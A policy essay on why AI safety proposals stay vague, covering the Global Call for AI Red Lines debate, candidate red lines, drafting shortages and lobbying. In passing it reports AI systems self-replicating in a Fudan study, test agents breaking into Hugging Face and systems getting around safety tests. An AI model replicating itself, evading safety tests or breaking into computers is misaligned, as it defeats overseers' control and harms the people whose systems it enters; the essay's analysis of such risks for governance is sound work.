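The people a rule would burden can sometimes influence when it starts. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act High-Risk Rules Timeline Fractures* reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the start of the AI Act's "high-risk" rules, which cover uses such as hiring and credit, to the readiness of technical standards. It is fair to give companies standards before expecting them to comply, but companies also help to write those standards, so some of them would have had a reason to work slowly. The final amendments instead set a fixed date for many of these rules, 2 December 2027, which is sixteen months later than planned, according to National Law Review. The delay also shows that a legislature can change a trigger when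 it becomes inconvenient, however carefully the trigger is drafted.

Better drafting would still help with most of these problems. Suppose Congress wanted to require approval before release once any model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The law could require CAISI to test the leading models every three months, and the approval requirement could take effect 30 days after a test showed that one of them had this ability. If CAISI missed two rounds of tests, the requirement would take effect anyway. (OpenAI's blueprint has the opposite default.) The requirement could expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, so a badly designed rule wouldn't last indefinitely. Officials would still have to decide how much help counts as guiding a novice, but they could do so before a company had a finished model waiting for release.

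## Broad coalitions, political exposure and hazardous information

Advocates sometimes know which policy they want but still leave out the details. A general text attracts more signatures, a detailed one gives opponents something to attack, and some details could do harm if published. More research would not remove these reasons, because they concern how other people will react.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

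Campaigners released the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign. The text describes dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment and warns that AI may become increasingly hard for people to control. It urges governments to agree on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

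More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, and by July 2026 the totals had passed 300 and 90. The signatories include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award, several former heads of state, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security. PauseAI, which wants to stop frontier training, also signed, as did Z.ai, a Chinese company that trains large models.

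The campaign defines a red line as a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, but the call contains no such prohibition. The FAQ gives examples, with a note that the campaign does not endorse any in particular. Gizmodo mocked the call's vagueness in the headline *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*.

### The argument over leaving the lines out

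Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and posts there as habryka, made the same complaint in more detail. He told CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, in the thread *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform* that he was glad about the project overall, but that "none of these lines seem very red to me".

Segerie answered that a specific line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team could not agree on wording, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good. He wanted diplomats to negotiate the lines and a technical body to turn them into measurable thresholds, which it could update. He argued that regulators in nuclear power and aviation pick a tolerable yearly chance of disaster, such as 1 in 10,000, and that having a number matters even though the exact figure is arbitrary.

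The organisers had also left out the word "extinction". Segerie wrote in the comments on the campaign's launch post that most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed a text centred on extinction. Early readers also found the phrase "losing meaningful human control" more concrete.

Habryka replied that the campaign's definition would fit almost any law on AI. He invented some terrible red lines that would fit it, including a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial fraction of the population. The organisers would presumably oppose that ban, so they must want a narrower set of policies than their text describes. He expected conflict later, once people discovered they had thought they were endorsing "drastically different things".

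Segerie is probably right that a specific line would have reduced the number of signatures. In September 2026, CeSIA and The Future Society helped to write a statement with a specific line, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely. Four days after publication, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed it. Comparing that with the 2025 count is unfair, because the 2025 organisers spent months collecting names before their launch. Also in September 2026, more than 60 signatories backed a demand for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

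Habryka is right that the signatures reveal little, as was true of the 2023 extinction statement. PauseAI and Z.ai almost certainly don't want the same limits on training. The organisers could have shown where signatories agreed, without losing any of them, by asking each to mark which of the FAQ's examples they supported.

### Testing two of the candidate lines

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* suggests that a red line should be clear and measurable, prohibit something obviously unacceptable, and apply everywhere. Most of the campaign's examples prohibit things that are obviously unacceptable but don't define them clearly.

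One of them would prohibit deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction", but it sets no minimum amount of help. Even a model that explains chemistry slightly better than a search engine helps a weapon-maker a little, and Habryka thought existing models had arguably crossed this line already. The World Economic Forum's contributors concede that such a line is hard to define, because the value of advice depends on what the user already knows.

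A regulator would need to measure how much the model helps, for example by having novices attempt parts of the work with and without it. Suppose 10% of the unaided group succeeded. Few governments would ban the model if 12% of the aided group succeeded, and nearly all would if 60% did. The candidate line sets no threshold between those figures. It also covers only deployment, so a company could keep a very dangerous model for its own use.

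Another candidate would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Read literally, the part about replication covers systems that developers had built before the campaign began. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two downloadable models had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, on computers the researchers had set up for the purpose. The part about improvement is too weak, because a company whose AI did nearly all its research could comply by having a manager approve each training run.

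When Habryka pressed him, Segerie offered more precise examples, including OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement. If AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months, OpenAI's policy is to halt development until it has suitable safeguards. But in May 2026 Segerie criticised this threshold in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. Seven months at five times the normal pace would amount to almost three years of progress. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the threshold had been crossed, and it has not defined a "generation".

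Segerie proposed a halt once AI could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. An independent body would measure this on a scale developed by the evaluator METR. The trigger is concrete, and he published it within eight months of the campaign's launch. It would be expensive to apply, because many two-month tasks would have to be created and timed. It would also be imprecise, because at the doubling rate reported by the UN's scientific panel, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two would move the halt by four to seven months.

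Better wording does not help much if the developer judges its own compliance. OpenAI had promised to pause development if its models reached the level its policy calls "critical". After its test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several experts said that its models appeared to have reached that level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI paused some training that summer, but it decided for itself how much to pause and for how long.

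### What the campaign had achieved by December 2026

The organisers published a list of steps that could lead to an agreement by their deadline.

| Step they suggested | What happened |
|---|---|
| The UN's scientific panel publishes a brief on clear, verifiable red lines | Its first brief was about the causes of loss of control |
| Governments endorse some red lines at the India summit in February 2026 | They signed a declaration with voluntary commitments |
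| The Global Dialogue in Geneva produces a document listing red lines in July 2026 | Governments met but did not negotiate a final text |
| By the end of 2026, a UN resolution invites negotiations, or a group of ministers launches them | Leaders of 21 countries called for more control of frontier AI but launched no negotiations |

The leaders' text, reproduced in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), comes closest to what the campaign wanted. Its signatories, from Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and other countries, asked for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could bring governments together when AI crosses capability thresholds, but proposed no thresholds. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) points out that the United States, China,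 Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories when the Dutch government published the text on 22 September.

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has also asked governments to agree on red lines and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). On 23 November, António Guterres gave member states another year to develop a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This implies that he did not expect one by the campaign's deadline. Even on autonomous weapons, which diplomats have discussed for more than a decade, ministers were still asking for treaty negotiations to begin, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

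With less than four weeks left, governments had not agreed on any new red lines. The campaign had received about 300 media mentions in its first weeks and a hearing at the Security Council, where Yoshua Bengio presented it. It had also held six workshops in five countries, where participants repeatedly named the same six areas of danger. It is hard to know how much of the later diplomacy resulted from the campaign. The leaders' text refers to AI systems that recently got around safety tests and broke into real computers, and those incidents probably influenced the diplomacy more than any letter did. By then Segerie had concluded that it was time to "write more clearly the red lines".

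### When deliberate ambiguity works

Richard Matland, a political scientist, argued in *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995) that an ambiguous policy gives officials room to experiment and learn if people broadly want the same thing. If they want different things, he argued, the policy becomes mostly symbolic, and the strongest group in each place decides what it means.

Environmental treaties illustrate both outcomes. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed governments to research and further talks without limiting any chemical. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. The 1992 climate convention aimed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define the word. Governments took 18 years to adopt a common limit of 2°C, and they still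 argue about who should cut emissions and by how much.

The campaign cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. As with ozone-depleting chemicals, only a few companies make the dangerous product. But the chemical companies could sell substitutes, whereas nobody has a substitute for the most capable AI. Governments also expect AI to bring them wealth and military power, so the climate convention is a more worrying comparison.

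Ambiguity can also make governments look closer to agreement than they are. At the Security Council meeting in September 2025, China and France both spoke in favour of human control over autonomous weapons, according to Segerie. But in 2018 China had defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that a weapon would qualify only if it could not be stopped once launched. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would hardly restrict them.

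A vague agreement is most useful when it specifies who will fill in the details and by when. The red lines campaign set a date but could not assign anyone to write the details. Companies can also sign vague agreements without changing what they do. Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* criticises another broad letter, whose signatories include executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for demanding action from everyone "without assigning a specific obligation to anyone".

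### The fear of sounding extreme

In December 2022 Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She had noticed that people who thought AI might kill everyone rarely considered trying to slow it down. Many assumed that coordination was hopeless, or that China or less careful developers would build it first. Some had friends who built AI and did not want to treat them as opponents. People in this group also disliked sounding hostile to technology, and tended to imagine that slowing AI would take drastic measures.

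Grace replied that it could mean ordinary things, such as persuading funders and researchers to avoid the most dangerous work. Societies already hold back some technologies that would be valuable to somebody, including human cloning. She also doubted that the public would be hard to convince. The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter three months later, which gave people a chance to test that view.

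Most polls supported her. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 51% of Americans favoured a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed it, even though it told respondents that experts disagreed. Politicians have also been more receptive than many advisers expected. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, recalls that people urged ControlAI to concentrate on "current issues". It instead briefed more than 150 British lawmakers about extinction and superintelligence, and 112 of them supported its campaign. Supporting a campaign is much easier than voting for a bill, but these 112 didn't find the subject too strange to support.

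These results show that people will support a frightening message, but not that they will support a detailed policy. Nobody appears to have experimentally compared a vague and a detailed version of the same AI proposal, so the closest evidence comes from other topics. In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009), Tomz and Van Houweling showed American voters candidates with either precise or vague positions. Vagueness did not put voters off and sometimes attracted them, especially when the candidate belonged to their own party, because they assumed that the candidate agreed with them. Habryka's worry about signatories is very similar.

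But some details add support. *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013) reports surveys in four countries that varied the terms of a hypothetical climate agreement. Support fell as the agreement's cost rose, but increased if more countries took part and if countries that missed their targets faced a small penalty. An advocate could therefore gain support by specifying enforcement and lose it by specifying the cost.

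Opponents of a proposal will also describe its details. When California was considering SB 1047, respondents to a poll for the state's Chamber of Commerce were told that the bill could lead to enormous fines for start-ups, and more opposed it than supported it. In polls by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, large majorities supported it.

### Party politics in 2025 and 2026

The political risk grew in 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, which gave advocates in Washington good reason to talk about China and national security instead of licensing. In August, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million. It first chose to oppose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Sponsoring a bill can attract well-funded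 opposition that signing an open letter does not.

Yet disagreement over detailed rules did not strictly follow party lines. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Two months later Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make federal testing of advanced AI compulsory. By mid-2026, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats in Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and Progressive Democrats of America.

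Which details a proposal contains seems to matter more than how many. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Three months earlier he had signed an order inviting companies to submit their models to the government before release. An American campaigner who proposed a UN inspectorate would have been refused, while one who proposed tests by the Commerce Department would have had a chance. A campaigner who named no inspector would have avoided the refusal but given up that chance.

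### Information that could do harm

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. In AI policy, the usual worry has been that if a government learns how powerful AI could become, it will try to build it first. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that merely talking about a race could encourage developers to neglect safety.

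The worry returned in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay urging the United States to treat superintelligence as a matter of national security. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. The essay may have influenced the recommendation, but the commission could also see for itself how fast AI was improving.

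Physicists faced a similar choice in 1939. Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their results on nuclear chain reactions secret, but a team in Paris published anyway, and within days German scientists were writing to their government about a possible bomb. Szilard's own warning to President Roosevelt helped start the American bomb project. Secrecy worked better in 1940. Enrico Fermi's group withheld its finding that pure graphite could be used in a reactor, and German scientists, who had tested impure graphite, turned to heavy water, which was scarce. But withholding research can also reveal its importance. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western papers on fission had stopped appearing and urged Stalin to start a bomb project.

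Hiding AI's strategic value achieves very little now that presidents discuss superintelligence at the UN and companies advertise what their models can do, though it might have achieved something in 2014. Technical details such as instructions for making a pathogen or getting around chip inspections would still help people who intend harm, but officials can usually act without making those details public. When Anthropic and OpenAI found flaws in widely used cryptography, they concealed the methods but told everyone which standards to adopt. Protecting hazardous information is therefore rarely a good reason to keep a policy vague.

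Some advisers keep their recommendations private because a minister may be more receptive to a policy that nobody has publicly demanded. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphael (2026) argues that a huge part of the work that mattered in the field happened privately, inside ministries and international bodies. He is well placed to know, and France did persuade the Security Council to treat loss of control over AI as a matter of international peace and security. But outsiders can't check his claim, because the work he describes was private.

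Private advice reaches only governments whose officials know the adviser. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a reader who wished Germany had its own CeSIA asked for a structured set of concrete requests to give to policymakers there.

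## Skills, incentives and money in the organisations that write proposals

The German reader's request may have had no answer because nobody had written one. Some proposals are vague because their writers chose to leave things out, but many are vague because few people in the field have drafting skills, and employers and funders have mostly rewarded other work.

### Why so few people draft

In May and June 2023, an advocate who posts on LessWrong as Orpheus held 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staff. *Speaking to Congressional Staffers About AI Risk* (Orpheus and hath, 2023) reports that many people asked whether Orpheus had draft legislation, ideally a short version written like a bill. Most of the AI governance people Orpheus consulted had never spoken to a congressional staffer.

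A comment below the dialogue gives several reasons why so few drafts existed. Drafting is difficult and demands more certainty than research. A researcher can recommend licensing and then list five considerations that might change the conclusion, but the drafter of a bill has to choose. Drafting also involves administrative questions, such as which agency should do a job, that bore many people who came to the subject through theories about AI. And a bad bill can do more damage than a bad paper. The commenter thought the field had guarded too heavily against bad bills and discouraged capable people from writing good ones, but accepted that others could reasonably disagree.

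This fear of bad bills resembles Flynn's case for waiting, but it has a different drawback. People who avoid drafting until they are sure which policy they want get no practice, so they may have nobody who can write a bill when they finally want one.

Another commenter, Zach, thought he knew of one person who was doing well in government but left for research. This person had gained some influence but couldn't use it, because the field had hardly any requests for the federal government. The story is second-hand, but it shows a problem with the advice to build a career first and choose policies later.

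The commenters disagreed about why more requests appeared in 2023. Zach, like Muehlhauser, credited earlier research on strategy, while another thought ChatGPT and GPT-4 had prompted officials to ask. The commenter who explained the lack of drafts thought people were mostly publishing ideas they already had, which would mean that a shortage of ideas was not the main obstacle.

The formal side of drafting a bill is easy enough to learn. Wagstaff, a researcher who worked for Senator Mark Kelly, had written papers and proposals but never a bill before starting one on AI literacy from a blank page (Wagstaff 2025). Congress's drafting office corrects the form of bills, and current AI models can produce passable legal text in minutes. The choices that go into a bill are still hard, and people usually learn from officials how to make them.

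### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe's *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of forum posts, blames how the field spends its money. He estimated that the United States had at least three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and argued that advocates should outnumber researchers.

He got this figure by going through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorting people mainly by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, counted government relations and communications staff as advocates, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors and his own staff of ten. The totals were 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 to 1. Counting all ten of his own staff as advocates would lower the ratio to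 3.1 to 1.

The imbalance is probably real, although Green-Lowe did not publish the list he based it on. But job titles don't show who drafts proposals. The early-warning memo he praises for its detail came from policy researchers, whom his method would count on the overstaffed side of the ratio. An organisation could also hire more lobbyists without having a specific proposal for them to promote.

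He suspects that funders prefer research because most of them have research backgrounds. Among staff who worked on AI safety grants at five major funders, he counted the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and five with experience of political advocacy. The second number is uncertain because only one person clearly qualified. He reached five by counting five doubtful cases as half an expert each and ten people with slight experience as 15% of an expert each.

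Green-Lowe had a stake in this argument, since several of these funders had turned down his organisation. A simpler explanation for some of the imbalance is that research is easier to assess. A funder can read a paper and count its citations, but a congressional office that accepts an advocate's amendment usually wants to keep that private.

### What three of the undrafted ideas would need

Green-Lowe's list of eleven "orphaned" policies is better evidence of a drafting shortage than the ratio is. To his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of them in adequate detail. One of them, the windfall clause, had tax brackets but no sample wording for a company's charter. Three others show how much the remaining work varies from policy to policy.

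The smallest drafting job is an antitrust waiver, which would let AI companies agree on minimum safety standards without fear of prosecution. It could be a letter of a few pages, signed by the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. The drafter would have to list the permitted subjects, exclude prices and output, and decide who keeps a record of the meetings. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so full protection would need an act of Congress. Green-Lowe reports that companies don't seem very afraid of prosecution but find the risk a convenient excuse not to talk. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI laboratories were discussing antitrust in Washington by October 2026.

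Compulsory insurance for frontier developers needs numbers that nobody has. Green-Lowe's own organisation never settled on a minimum amount of cover. Suppose Congress required $1 billion, the level of damage that counts as catastrophic under the state laws. To break even, an insurer would need at least $1 million a year if the annual chance of such a loss were 0.1%, and at least $10 million if it were 1%. No record of past disasters shows which estimate is closer. A drafter would also have to set the deductible, list the exclusions, and make sure the insurer could pay after a disaster that bankrupted other firms.

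The hard part of banning lethal autonomous weapons is defining them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested banning those that weigh less than 400 grams, which would cover swarms of small drones that hunt people but not weapons that destroy tanks. The figure seems to come from an 1868 declaration against small exploding projectiles. A manufacturer could get around the ban with a 450-gram drone, so a drafter would need evidence about how heavy such weapons are likely to be, and perhaps a better measure than weight. A group including Argentina and the Philippines submitted a draft protocol in 2023, though Green-Lowe thought no country had written a treaty text. Some orphaned policies may therefore have backers he hadn't heard of.

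### Should most ideas stay undrafted?

One reader of the catalogue replied that a field should propose far more policies than it drafts, because a few policies probably do most of the good and many that look promising turn out to be harmful or impractical. The reader gave quick opinions on ten of the eleven ideas and thought only three were both clearly good and important: the antitrust waiver, a crisis hotline and monitoring computing power. The reader also thought that insurance might encourage companies to take more risks, and that the effect of a campaign against autonomous weapons was hard to predict.

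Green-Lowe accepted five or ten ideas for every draft, but he objected to spending five or ten times as long on ideas as on drafting. If an idea takes a week to propose and a bill takes ten weeks to write, a field that produces ten ideas for every bill should still spend half its time writing bills.

His argument is stronger, mainly because drafting is one of the best ways to find bad ideas, as his staff found when they considered NIST as a home for their proposed office. A quick opinion about whether insurance is "robustly good" can't show that no insurer would sell the policy. But the reader's verdicts help in deciding where to start, and a two-page outline would be enough to rule out some ideas.

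The reader also asked whether any organisation specialised in turning general proposals into legislation. Green-Lowe knew of none.

### The rise and fall of the Center for AI Policy

His own organisation, the Center for AI Policy, came closest. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, most of whom soon left. According to Green-Lowe, it averaged about six full-time staff and reached ten only in January 2025. In less than two years it held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and three offices accepted changes to their bills, none of which passed.

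The center published its model bill in April 2024. A year later it revised the bill to appeal more to Republicans, relying more on private auditors and less on officials. Besides requiring permits and audits, the bill would have made developers share liability for catastrophes with other companies and users who helped cause them. People could have sued together over an AI disaster that cost them at least $1 billion. Wholesalers who sold 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter would have had to report the sales.

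By mid-2025 the center had run out of money, and Kraus announced in its newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that the center was closing. In its last normal week, a colleague finished estimating what the model bill would cost government and industry, a figure that most proposals in this field still lack.

Congress never passed the bill. The three federal proposals of 2026 described earlier would also put a regulator in the Commerce Department, but perhaps more because Commerce already works on AI than because of the center's draft.

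The closure only partly supports Green-Lowe's view of funders, because a funder that valued drafting could still have turned the center down. In its rejection email, which he published, Open Philanthropy praised the center's detailed policy ideas but doubted its political skills and found its lobbying record too weak. It also wrote that several other advocacy groups were doing great work and that there were too few donors for them all. A former employee says the center hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and had internal disagreements about its direction.

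Better drafting may also achieve little if few politicians want the result. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum post, counts roughly three members of Congress who push for safety even when it hurts them. By that count, the main shortage is of sponsors. But sponsors with small staffs most need proposals that are already drafted, and the number of members who publicly discuss the most serious risks has been doubling about every five and a half months.

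### What American charities may say

Most American research institutes are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. The law bars these charities from supporting candidates and limits how much they can lobby. Some researchers cite these rules as a reason not to recommend policies, but the limits are looser than they tend to assume.

A charity lobbies directly when it tells legislators or their staff what it thinks of specific legislation. The legislation can be a specific proposal that nobody has introduced yet, so sending a senator a model bill and asking them to sponsor it would normally count. Appeals to the public also count as lobbying if they urge people to contact legislators.

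A charity that chooses to have its lobbying measured by spending may spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. An institute with a budget of $2 million could therefore spend $250,000, enough to employ somebody to write bills and discuss them with Congress. It could use up to a quarter of that allowance for appeals to the public. Charities that don't choose this test face a vaguer rule, that lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of their activities, which gives their lawyers more reason for caution.

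Several kinds of specific policy work don't count as lobbying. Nonpartisan research may "advocate a particular position or viewpoint" if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. A widely available study can favour a particular bill, as long as it doesn't directly encourage readers to act on it. A charity can also give technical advice to a congressional committee that has requested it in writing. Advice on an agency's regulations isn't lobbying either, so an institute could draft a complete data-centre reporting rule for the Commerce Department, with thresholds and deadlines.

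The tax rules explain why charities don't run large lobbying campaigns, but not why their papers leave out the agency, the threshold or the cost. The rules probably have more influence on funders. Private foundations pay a tax on grants earmarked for lobbying, and donors can't deduct gifts to 501(c)(4) groups, which can lobby without a spending limit. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, which was a 501(c)(4) group, guessed in 2025 that direct advocacy received about 2.5% (plausibly 1% to 15%) of the money spent on AI safety, or $20 million a year.

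### Companies can afford to fill in the details

AI companies have none of these shortages. Corporate lobbying money typically pays for advising officials and drafting legislative proposals, often through industry groups, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. A company's lawyers can work out which threshold would exempt a product and which definition would burden a rival.

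Companies also benefit from choosing which details to leave open. OpenAI's blueprint, for example, does not specify the deadline for government tests. A legislator without another draft to compare it with might not notice the omission.

AI companies' spending on lobbying has grown quickly. Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). At that rate, the three companies would spend about $30 million a year, 50% more than the estimate for the whole AI safety movement's direct advocacy.

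The gap looks even wider in staff numbers. Fortune (2026) reports that six technology and AI companies employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than five times Green-Lowe's 2025 count of advocates. The comparison is rough because companies also lobby on taxes, government contracts and many other issues. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors had also given more than $180 million to political groups before the November elections.

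Some lobbying money supports AI regulation, although an advocate quoted by POGO complained that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic wants binding tests, and it spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, partly on AI safety standards (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)). But Anthropic would have to follow the rules it helps to write, so drafters with no product to sell are still needed.

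Nobody appears to have repeated Green-Lowe's count, so it is hard to tell whether the balance between researchers and advocates has changed. But independent groups draft more than they used to. ControlAI has written a bill for the British Parliament, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has written a treaty, and there is now a detailed plan for the crisis hotline in Green-Lowe's catalogue.

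Advocates also get to comment on important bills. In September 2026, Semafor reported that AI laboratories and public advocacy groups were giving congressional staff feedback on an AI safety bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. The senators had not released the text, so only people with contacts in those offices could check its details.
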